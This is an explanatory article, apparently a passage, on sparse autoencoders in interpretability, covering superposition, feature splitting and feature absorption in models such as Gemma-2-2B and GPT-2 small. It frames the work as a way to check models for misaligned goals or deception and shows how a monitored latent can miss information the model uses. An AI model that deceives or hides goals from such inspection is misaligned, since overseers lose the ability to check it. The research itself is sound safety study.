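# Feature splitting, feature absorption and whether a neural network has a definitive list of concepts

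## Sparse dictionaries and the hope of checking every concept in a network

Developers train a neural network on data but do not choose what the numbers inside it stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers mean after training. One of their core tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Many of these items respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or the word "the" in mathematical prose.

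When researchers train larger dictionaries on the same network, broad items split into several narrower ones (feature splitting), and specific items take over cases that a general item should cover (feature absorption). Both bear on whether a network has a definitive list of concepts for a dictionary to recover. If it does, someone could in principle read the whole list to check whether the model has a misaligned goal, meaning one that the model pursues and its developers did not intend. Finding no such goal in one dictionary is much weaker evidence that the model has none if the list changes with the dictionary.

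### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. The list has 2,048 entries in Qwen3-1.7B and 5,120 in Qwen3.5-27B, two of the open models for which *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides trained SAEs. A list of 2,048 numbers is also a point in 2,048-dimensional space, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from this geometry.

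The obvious way to read the list is one entry at a time. In some layers, each entry is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond cleanly to one thing, such as a curve, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons like this one polysemantic.

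So the field turned from single neurons to directions, which can run through many neurons at once. A feature, in this usage, is a property of the input or of the network's own state that the network represents internally. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activations are roughly a sum:

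$$x \approx a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + a_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Only the final sum has to be linear, so the features can be very complicated functions of the text.

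Elhage and colleagues said they had trouble defining a feature. They considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, roughly that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. They also warned against settling on a definition too early. The warning was a good one, because this definition assumes that a large enough network would sort its concepts into separate units, which is close to assuming that a definitive list of concepts exists.

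A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than $m$ features in that space by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which a reading along one direction also picks up some of whatever lies along the overlapping ones. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom appear together.

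The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each take the value 1 with probability $p$, independently, and 0 otherwise. The network stores both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder estimates the first feature as the positive part of $h$ and the second as the positive part of $-h$. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero. This happens with probability $p^2$, or once in 10,000 inputs if each feature appears in 1% of them. In that case the decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance (the general formula is $1 - p/(1-p)$). The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are.

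Networks learn arrangements of this kind in training, without having them built in. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the networks kept only the five most important. As the features became sparser, the networks kept more of them, in overlapping directions.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) went beyond toy models and examined four families of real language models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Such models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The token directions in the models' output layers did overlap, and the average squared overlap shrank roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, as geometry predicts for vectors packed this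 tightly. This is good evidence that superposition occurs outside toy networks, but it concerns only tokens, whose number is known in advance, and nobody has a comparable count for abstract concepts.

### From probes to dictionaries

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations alone to separate labelled examples, such as sentences in French from sentences in other languages. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that concept. Probes take little compute, but each one tests only a property that somebody thought to name. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score does not show that a feature is missing. In the two-feature example, a linear reading recovers half of what is there, while a slightly more sophisticated one recovers almost everything.

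Dictionary learning does without the labels. It starts from the activations alone and tries to find both the directions and the strengths. On its face this is hopeless, since it means working out thousands of strengths from a few hundred numbers. Bricken and colleagues explain that the problem becomes solvable only because nearly all of the strengths are zero on any one input. Exact solutions are still very expensive to compute, and an SAE learns an approximate one with two simple maps:

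$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

The activation vector $x$ has $n$ entries, and the code $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, usually many more than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets some entries to zero. In early designs these are the negative entries, and in many recent ones they are all entries below a learned threshold. Each of the $M$ entries is a latent. A latent's row in $W_{enc}$ and its bias determine when it fires, and its column in $W_{dec}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's release of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reserve "latent" for these learned items and "feature" for what the network itself represents. Bricken and colleagues used "feature" for both. The distinction is useful because researchers dispute whether latents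 match features.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents by adding up their strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. *Gemma Scope 2* and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead penalize the number of active latents, whatever their strengths. Another variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries.

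This loss does not reward a latent for matching a human concept. It also does not reward a latent for matching a unit that the network's later layers use, because the training does not involve those layers. The method assumes that the shortest accurate description of the activations is also the meaningful one. This assumption often holds, but the loss rewards only a short, accurate description, and such a description can divide concepts in odd ways.

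Researchers describe an SAE by its dictionary size, or width, $M$, which is the number of latents, and its L0, which is the average number of latents active on one input. A lower L0 means a sparser code. They set $M$ directly and adjust L0 through $\lambda$ or a target value. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on one layer of 512 neurons. For selected layers of each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues offer sizes from about 16,000 to a million, with L0 between 10 and 150. Most of the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* have 16 latents for every dimension of the model, a round multiple that is unlikely to be an estimate of how many features the model has.

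Larger SAEs are more accurate. Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the layer's contribution to predicting the next token remained. With 4,096 latents, 79% remained, and with 131,072, 94.5% did. They advised caution with such percentages because they expected a long tail of rare features, where each further gain takes more latents than the last.

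### Reading a latent from its texts

Training produces latents that are numbered but not labeled. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run the network over a large body of text, record where the latent fires and how strongly, guess its meaning from those passages, and then test the guess. Bricken and colleagues did this in detail for latent 3450 in their dictionary of 4,096. It fired on passages in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which suggested that it responds to Arabic script.

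Arabic script is easy to recognise by computer, so the researchers could score every token for it. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired were. This share rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when it was highly active. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the activations made the network worse at predicting Arabic text. The single neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so inspecting neurons one by one would have missed the concept almost completely.

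The latent also misses cases. In a sample of passages, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues worried more about false alarms than about misses, which makes sense for people trying to show that a latent has one meaning. Misses are the greater danger for someone trying to establish that a concept is absent, because the concept can be present even when the latent does not fire.

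They chose this latent partly because it was easy to test. A simple program could not adequately check most of the others, such as one for text about fantasy games, so their labels depend more on somebody's reading of examples.

### The proposal to enumerate every feature

Researchers hoped to list all of a network's features before they used SAEs to find them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they wanted to be confident that models will never do things such as "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate". They said it was unclear how anyone could show this, but they thought the ability "to identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool. A complete enumeration would allow statements that begin with "no feature in this network" or "every feature in this network", which a safety guarantee needs. It might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for, which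 no probe can do.

They added a caveat that later discussion sometimes omits. They expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, since a model that can follow a crime novel needs some representation of lying. Finding no "deceptive behavior" feature was therefore not quite their goal. They had in mind the subtler claim that deception features play no part in certain circuits, the chains of computation that connect features to one another and to the output. Supporting that claim requires a full list of features and an account of how they interact, and that account would have to hold for every input the model might meet, including inputs unlike its training data.

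Superposition was an obstacle to listing every feature in a network. Without it, features could line up with neurons, and listing the neurons would list the features. Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with it: build networks that have no superposition, recover the overlapping directions after training, or combine the two. By 2023 Bricken and colleagues had given up on the first approach, because they had trained networks in which only one neuron fires at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

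Their small calculation shows why. Take a single on-off neuron and four equally common properties, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron. The remaining option was to recover the separate concepts after training, and SAEs became the main tool for this.

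In the same 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents come in families, which grow with the dictionary. One latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, became three when they went from 512 latents to 4,096, and many more at 16,384. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features", which they called the "true features", that the method would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. This gave the enumeration proposal a specific set of features to list. If they are right, a small dictionary is a coarse summary of that set, and choosing exactly the right size matters less than one might fear.

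"Towards Monosemanticity" takes no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. It adds that features may not all be single directions, and that on some theories the search for a "correct number of features" may not be well-posed. As the dictionaries grew toward 131,072 latents, 256 for every neuron in the layer, new and rarer latents kept appearing, and the researchers concluded that they had not found all the features of the one-layer network.

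Both the proposal and the conjecture come from early work on very small networks. Researchers have since trained SAEs on models with 27 billion parameters, but it is still an open question whether networks have the kind of feature list that the proposal assumed. The list must be finite, so that an inspector can get through every feature. It must also be privileged, meaning that a second dictionary trained on the same network could not produce a different list with an equal claim to be the right one.

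## How features split and how specific features absorb general ones

Splitting often produces narrow latents that are easy to find by their labels. Absorption is harder to notice because a general latent fails to activate on some inputs that fit its label, and nobody could guess these exceptions from the label alone.

### How one latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues looked into why their single base64 latent had split into three in the dictionary of 4,096 latents. Together the three covered roughly the same tokens as the original. One fired mostly on letters and one mostly on digits. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, puts neighbouring digits into a single token. A token made of digits is therefore followed by something other than a digit, so the digit latent adds much less to the model's scores for digit tokens than the letter latent does. This difference in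 their effect on the model's next prediction is a reason to keep the two latents separate.

The remaining latent had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces in a row. Following this clue, the researchers decoded the passages on which each of the three latents fired most strongly. Only this latent's passages contained stretches of readable text, so it apparently responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

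Latents for technical writing split in a similar way. In the dictionary of 512 latents, one fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384, a narrower version fires on "the" in text about machine learning and raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier" instead. Bricken and colleagues also linked latents from different dictionaries that fire on similar tokens. Latents at one size both split and merged to form those at the next, so the links did not form a tree.

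Differences in the model's predictions are good evidence that a split reflects something in the model. Without them, the split might result from the training objective alone. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two true features, each a round cloud of random points in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best possible dictionary of two latents, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The extra latents have only the random scatter of the points to describe.

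Makelov and colleagues also found a puzzling split in a real model, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. At least ten latents divide up a property of word position that has only two values, and each fires on a small set of prompts with no visible theme. Nobody seems to have tested whether these latents play different roles in the model. Until someone does, the number of latents in such a family is weak evidence of how many underlying features there are.

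### Counting splits with a probe

To study splitting systematically, researchers need a concept that a computer can check on every token. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) chose the first letter of a word. They used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations at the new word and trained a linear probe on them for each letter of the alphabet. Then they compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of *Gemma Scope 2*.

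In a layer 0 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents matched the probe for "L". Latent 7112 fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L".

The researchers also wanted to detect such splits automatically. They used a sparse probe, which is a linear probe that may read only $k$ latents, and scored it by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision $P$ (the share of its positive answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases that it catches):

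$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Chanin and colleagues count an added latent as part of a split if letting the probe use it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For "L", going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and every later addition raised it by less than 0.01. For "N", no addition raised F1 by as much as 0.01, so a probe using one latent performs nearly as well as a probe using several. They chose 0.03 because thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 work about equally well, and 0.03 is the middle of that range. By this measure, splits are more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

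They do not regard a split like that of "L" as a problem. Anyone who searches the labels for "starts with L" will find both latents, and for some purposes the finer pair is more useful. However, the test detects only large pieces. If a hundred latents each took over a fraction of a percent of the words that start with "S", none would raise F1 by 0.03, and the test would miss the split.

### Why a sparser code leaves holes in a general latent

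Absorption follows from simple arithmetic on the SAE's loss, provided that one feature never appears without another.

Suppose two features have orthogonal directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, each of length 1. The parent, $w_1$, might be "starts with S", and the child, $w_2$, might be the word "short". Because "short" starts with S, the child never appears without the parent. Suppose also that the parent appears alone with probability 0.20, both appear with probability 0.05, and neither appears with probability 0.75. The activation vector $x$ in these three cases is $w_1$, $w_1 + w_2$ and zero.

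A faithful SAE has one latent per feature. It uses one latent when the parent is alone and two when the child is there as well, so on average

$$L0 = 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30.$$

Now change the child's latent so that it adds $w_1$ and $w_2$ together, and switch the parent's latent off whenever the child is present. One latent is enough in both cases:

$$L0 = 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.25.$$

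The reconstruction is still perfect. The code has become sparser at no cost in accuracy, which is exactly what the training objective asks for.

In SAEs that penalize the sum of activation strengths (the L1 norm), the reduction in the penalty depends on how long the decoder directions can be, because a latent with a longer direction can produce the same output with a weaker activation. Designers often prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. The merged direction $w_1 + w_2$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a latent whose decoder direction has length 1 needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, to reconstruct it.

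| Input | Probability | Faithful code: parent latent, child latent | Absorbed code: parent latent, child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| parent alone | 0.20 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| parent and child | 0.05 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

The average L1 penalty is $0.20 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$ for the faithful code and $0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.41$, or about 0.27, for the absorbed code. Chanin and colleagues let the decoder directions have any length in their proof, which lowers the absorbed code's penalty to 0.25.

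An ordinary SAE encoder can produce the absorbed code. With an encoder that sets negative values to zero (a function called ReLU), these weights are sufficient:

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((w_1 - w_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\, w_2 \cdot x\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = z_1\, w_1 + z_2\, \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

When the parent is alone, $x = w_1$, so $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and the output is $w_1$. When both are present, the two terms in the parent's encoder cancel, so $z_1 = 0$. The child's latent is $\sqrt{2}$, and the output is $w_1 + w_2$. The term $-w_2$ in the parent's encoder makes the parent's latent fire on S, except on "short".

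Training changes weights in small steps, so it also matters whether there is a gradual path from the faithful code to the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues show that there is. They replace $-w_2$ in the parent's encoder by $-\delta w_2$ and let the child's decoder be $w_2 + \delta w_1$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (absorbed). The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the L1 cost is

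$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent is alone. Each small increase in $\delta$ lowers the cost. This remains true with decoders of length 1, where the cost on a joint input is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. If the penalty counts active latents instead, the whole saving arrives at $\delta = 1$, when the parent's latent finally goes silent.

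In this example the parent's latent has perfect precision but only 80% recall, since the parent is present in 25% of inputs and its latent fires on 20%. The usual inspections would miss the problem. Every text on which the parent's latent fires starts with S, and comparing directions would show a perfect match, since its decoder direction is exactly $w_1$. The child's latent fires only on "short", so a person would label it "short", and the extra $w_1$ is visible only in its decoder.

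Shi and colleagues note that the proof only compares codes within a single family, with features at right angles and always at the same strength, so it does not establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. Chanin and colleagues tested what SAEs learn in practice by training them on artificial data. They used four features in 50 dimensions, one present in 25% of inputs and three in 5% each, and an SAE with four latents. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features appeared only alongside the common one, still in 5% of inputs, the SAE learned the absorbed code for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

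Small departures from the ideal case weaken absorption but don't remove it. In one variant, the parent's strength varies slightly from input to input. A merged latent cannot adjust the parent's share separately, so the parent's latent fires weakly to correct for the variation. It fires at 1.00 when the parent is alone and at 0.22 when the child is also present, and it drops to zero if the parent's strength falls to 0.75. In another variant, the child appears without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fires at 0.67 when both are present. A threshold set for clear activations could miss these weakened cases as well.

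Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a Top-K SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of its strongest latents, on a slightly larger artificial data set and found the same pattern. Because the number of active latents is fixed, merging parent and child makes room for another latent, which improves the reconstruction.

The word "absorption" has another use that is easy to confuse with this one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to the case in which one general latent, such as "fruit", replaces the specific latents for apple, banana and pear. Suppose that $k$ of the specific features are present at once, and that each adds the shared direction plus a detail of its own of size $\alpha$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, coding each one separately costs $\lambda k$ and loses nothing. A single general latent costs $\lambda$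 and loses the details, an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general latent is cheaper once

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ when two specific features are present, but when only one is present, no penalty is high enough. Here the sparser code loses information, while in the "short" example it keeps all the information and moves it to another latent. Only cases like the "short" example count as absorption below.

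### The missing S in "short"

The "short" example comes from an SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It reaches an F1 of 0.81, and most people who read the texts on which it fires would label it that way. It does not fire on the token "short", although the linear probe detects the S in the activations and the model can spell the word. Instead, the SAE activates latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

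Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 supplied the missing "starts with S" information. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction (0 would mean no relation and 1 the same direction). That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, low enough to overlook in a list of latents ranked by similarity. But on "short", latent 1085 is about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is when it fires, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the activations.

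To find out whether the model uses this contribution, they ablated the latents one at a time, setting each to zero and recording how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the other 25 letters. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that only the ablated latent would change the model's output. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the correct letter's lead by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5.

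They repeated the experiment after removing only latent 1085's small component along the probe's "starts with S" direction, to check whether the model uses that component or looks up the spelling of "short" from the identity of the word. The large effect disappeared, so the component drives the answer. In this SAE, it comes from a latent that anyone would label "short".

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, which is the kind of unevenness that absorption would produce. The edits worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

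### How often absorption happens

One word in one SAE could be a curiosity. Chanin and colleagues therefore defined a rate that they could compute for hundreds of SAEs. For each letter, they first use the sparse probe to find the main latent, or all the main latents if the concept has split. Then they collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent and the linear probe still gives the right letter (a random 200 if there are more), and run an ablation on each one. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect passes two tests. Its direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect must exceed that of the next latent by at least 1.0. The rate is

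$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of true cases that the linear probe recognises}}$$

The denominator leaves out words whose first letter the probe cannot identify, so the rate does not count it as an SAE failure when the activations may lack that information.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested. The average rate in the Gemma Scope SAEs reached about 0.35, and it rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. The rate had no clear pattern across layers and varied widely from letter to letter. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including some Top-K SAEs.

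The arithmetic above explains the effect of sparsity, since each saved activation reduces the loss more when the penalty is heavier. Size probably matters because a larger dictionary has room for more latents that respond to single words, and each of these can take over representing the first letter of its word. Training a bigger dictionary may therefore not solve the problem. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, points to a similar tension on other tasks. Larger dictionaries generally rebuilt the activations better and had latents that were easier to interpret individually, but in designs without a built-in hierarchy they could be worse at isolating a concept.

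A higher L0 reduces absorption but increases other errors. In the first-letter task, latents in low-L0 SAEs tended to be right when they fired but missed many cases, while latents in high-L0 SAEs caught most cases but produced many false positives. The best latent did not match the linear probe at any setting. The L0 that gave the best F1 also differed between letters, so no single L0 suits every concept.

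The rate is likely to be too low because the measure misses cases in which two or more latents share the missing direction, or in which the main latent fires faintly, as it did in the artificial data with varying strengths. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. At around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it will give its answer. After that, switching off latents at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not they absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in the later layers, but they cannot confirm it with this measure.

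They suggest a version without ablation for those layers. It asks what share of the activation's component along the probe direction $d_p$ comes from a single latent $l$:

$$\frac{\hat{a}_l \cdot d_p}{a \cdot d_p}$$

Here $a$ is the full activation vector and $\hat{a}_l$ is what latent $l$ adds to the reconstruction. A latent whose share exceeds a chosen threshold counts as absorbing. This measure is faster, works at any layer and can add up the shares of several latents, but it no longer shows that the model uses the component.

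There are also reasons for caution in the other direction. The researchers set the thresholds by hand after looking at examples, though they report that any effect threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 works about equally well. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has estimated how often the measure detects absorption where there is none. All the rates for real models come from spelling. First letters are convenient because the right answer is always known. The word "short" belongs to "starts with S" by definition, but few of the concepts that matter for safety have such clear boundaries.

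In the later study *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that absorption accounts for only part of what latents miss. They repeated the first-letter task on 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with 168,964 tokens. Across SAEs, the absorption rate correlated weakly with how often a letter's latent missed its tokens (0.15), but strongly with how often the latent missed a token on which another latent associated with the letter fired (0.95). Some very sparse SAEs had no latent at all for a given letter, so none could absorb it. In other cases the model itself represented the letter weakly. Of 243 Indonesian verbs with the prefix "meN-" that the probe classified correctly and the main latent missed, only 6 were absorbed.

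Where absorption occurred, it was spread across many latents. In a Top-K SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a typical letter had about 79 absorbing latents. Most were for single words or word stems, often along with translations such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each accounted for about 1% of the tokens that the main latent missed. Together, in the two larger sizes of Top-K dictionary at low L0, the absorbing latents accounted for between 50% and 71%. Patching the "starts with S" latent by adding the latents that cover its gaps would therefore require finding dozens of them, under labels unrelated to spelling.

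### Human concepts and the model's own units

All of these measurements start from a concept that people chose, such as "starts with S", but the model may use different categories. If so, latent 6510 might be a complete latent for some other concept that excludes "short". Calling it a failure when the latent doesn't activate on "short" would then only mean that the latent doesn't match a human label.

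Zhang, Lin and colleagues found good evidence for this objection. In a Top-K SAE with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for "S" fires on something closer to "an S near the start of the token". It missed 682 test tokens that begin with S, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens begin with S. Neither concept is a special case of the other, but they overlap on tokens such as "stasis", where the SAE uses the more specific one.

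None of the 7,067 absorbing latents found across 31 of the SAEs fired only on tokens starting with the letter of the latent it replaced. On average, about half of an absorbing latent's tokens began with some other letter. The arithmetic assumes that the specific feature occurs only where the general one does, which describes the human labels better than the latents. The general latent can also fail to fire for a different reason. In the Top-K SAEs, the encoder usually gave the general latent a positive score on the missed tokens, but other latents scored higher and filled the available places, so the encoder didn't need to make an exception for those tokens.

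The mismatch extends beyond spelling. Zhang, Lin and colleagues wrote word lists such as weekdays and months and checked whether the latent for each list fired where the latent for its broader group, such as time, also fired. In 60% of cases it did not, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same group. When they started from the SAE and looked for human descriptions, they found more hierarchy. For example, a latent for news agencies and broadcasters such as Reuters and CNN sat under a broader one for news media. Among pairs whose broader latent was still fairly specific, 70% were related in this way. The latents seem to have their own hierarchy, which only partly agrees with the human one.

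If the objection is that the model has no "starts with S" information at the token "short", and that only a human would expect any, then the ablation refutes it. The model's answer depended on a component along the "starts with S" direction. The SAE put this component in latent 1085, and latent 6510 did not activate.

The ablation does not show whether "starts with S" is a separate unit in the model. The researchers found the direction by training a probe on human labels, and their prompts asked for first letters, so the experiment shows only that the model can use the information when a task requires it. Two accounts of latent 1085 fit the result equally well. The model may have one feature for the word and another for its first letter, which the SAE merged. Or the model's own feature for "short" may already include the spelling, in which case latent 1085 copied it correctly. The first account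 is certainly right for the artificial data, because the researchers built those features themselves. Nobody has an independent list of Gemma-2-2B's features to check against, and one of the main disputes about feature lists is whether latents of this kind are compounds of simpler parts.

The two accounts have the same practical consequence for someone who relies on the labels. A person monitoring latent 6510 to learn when the model was using the fact that a word starts with S would have seen no activation on "short", even though that fact was determining the model's answer.

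## The view that the list depends on the dictionary

In the SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent for the word "short" also carried part of the direction for "starts with S". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that compound latents are common in large dictionaries, while small dictionaries leave features out. If they are right, enlarging the dictionary adds missing features but also introduces compound latents, so no dictionary size gives a correct list.

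They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if it has no alternative versions, and complete if it includes every feature needed to explain what the network does. It is atomic if none of its units divides into simpler ones. Researchers first hoped to find such units in neurons or in attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. After neurons proved polysemantic, SAEs became the main candidate. In effect, Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about "true features" is that a large enough SAE would meet all three conditions.

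### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary size each time. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All ten reconstruct the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Replacing these activations with zeros makes the model's predictions worse. The last column below gives the share of this damage that is avoided by replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction instead.

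| Model | Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
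| GPT-2 small | 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 43.4 | 1.72 | 98.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32,768 | 41.5 | 1.59 | 98.5% |

L0 barely changes from 6,144 latents upward, so the larger dictionaries have lower error without using more latents per token. The first doubling reduces the error by 18%, and the last, to 98,304 latents, still reduces it by 6%.

A larger dictionary could improve the reconstruction by describing the same features more finely or by adding features that the smaller one lacked. To tell these apart, Leask and colleagues invented a method called stitching. An SAE's output is a sum of separate contributions, so a researcher can build a hybrid from two SAEs of the same layer:

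$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\, w_i + \sum_{j \in B} g_j(x)\, u_j$$

Here $A$ is a set of latents from the smaller SAE, with directions $w_i$ and activations $f_i(x)$. $B$ is a set of latents from the larger SAE, with directions $u_j$ and activations $g_j(x)$. The vector $b$ is a weighted average of the two decoder biases, which are almost identical.

Suppose an input contains a feature of strength 1 along the unit vector $u$. If the smaller SAE has no latent for this feature, the feature contributes 1 to the squared error, and adding the larger SAE's latent reduces this to 0. If the smaller SAE already has such a latent, the error starts at 0, and adding a duplicate makes the output $2u$ and raises the error to 1. The change in error therefore indicates whether the added latent represents a feature that the smaller SAE lacks.

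Leask and colleagues added the latents of the 1,536-latent dictionary one at a time to the 768-latent dictionary. A latent tended to reduce the error if its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and to increase the error if it was above 0.7. Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so the researchers used this similarity to classify the larger dictionary's latents. They call those below the threshold novel latents and those above it reconstruction latents. For the Gemma pair, they used a threshold of about 0.4, because that was where added latents went from reducing the error to increasing it.

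By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) are novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". Its similarity to the closest latents in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fires, error is higher than usual by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. The other novel latents show a similar pattern on average. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the improvement that comes from doubling the dictionary size.

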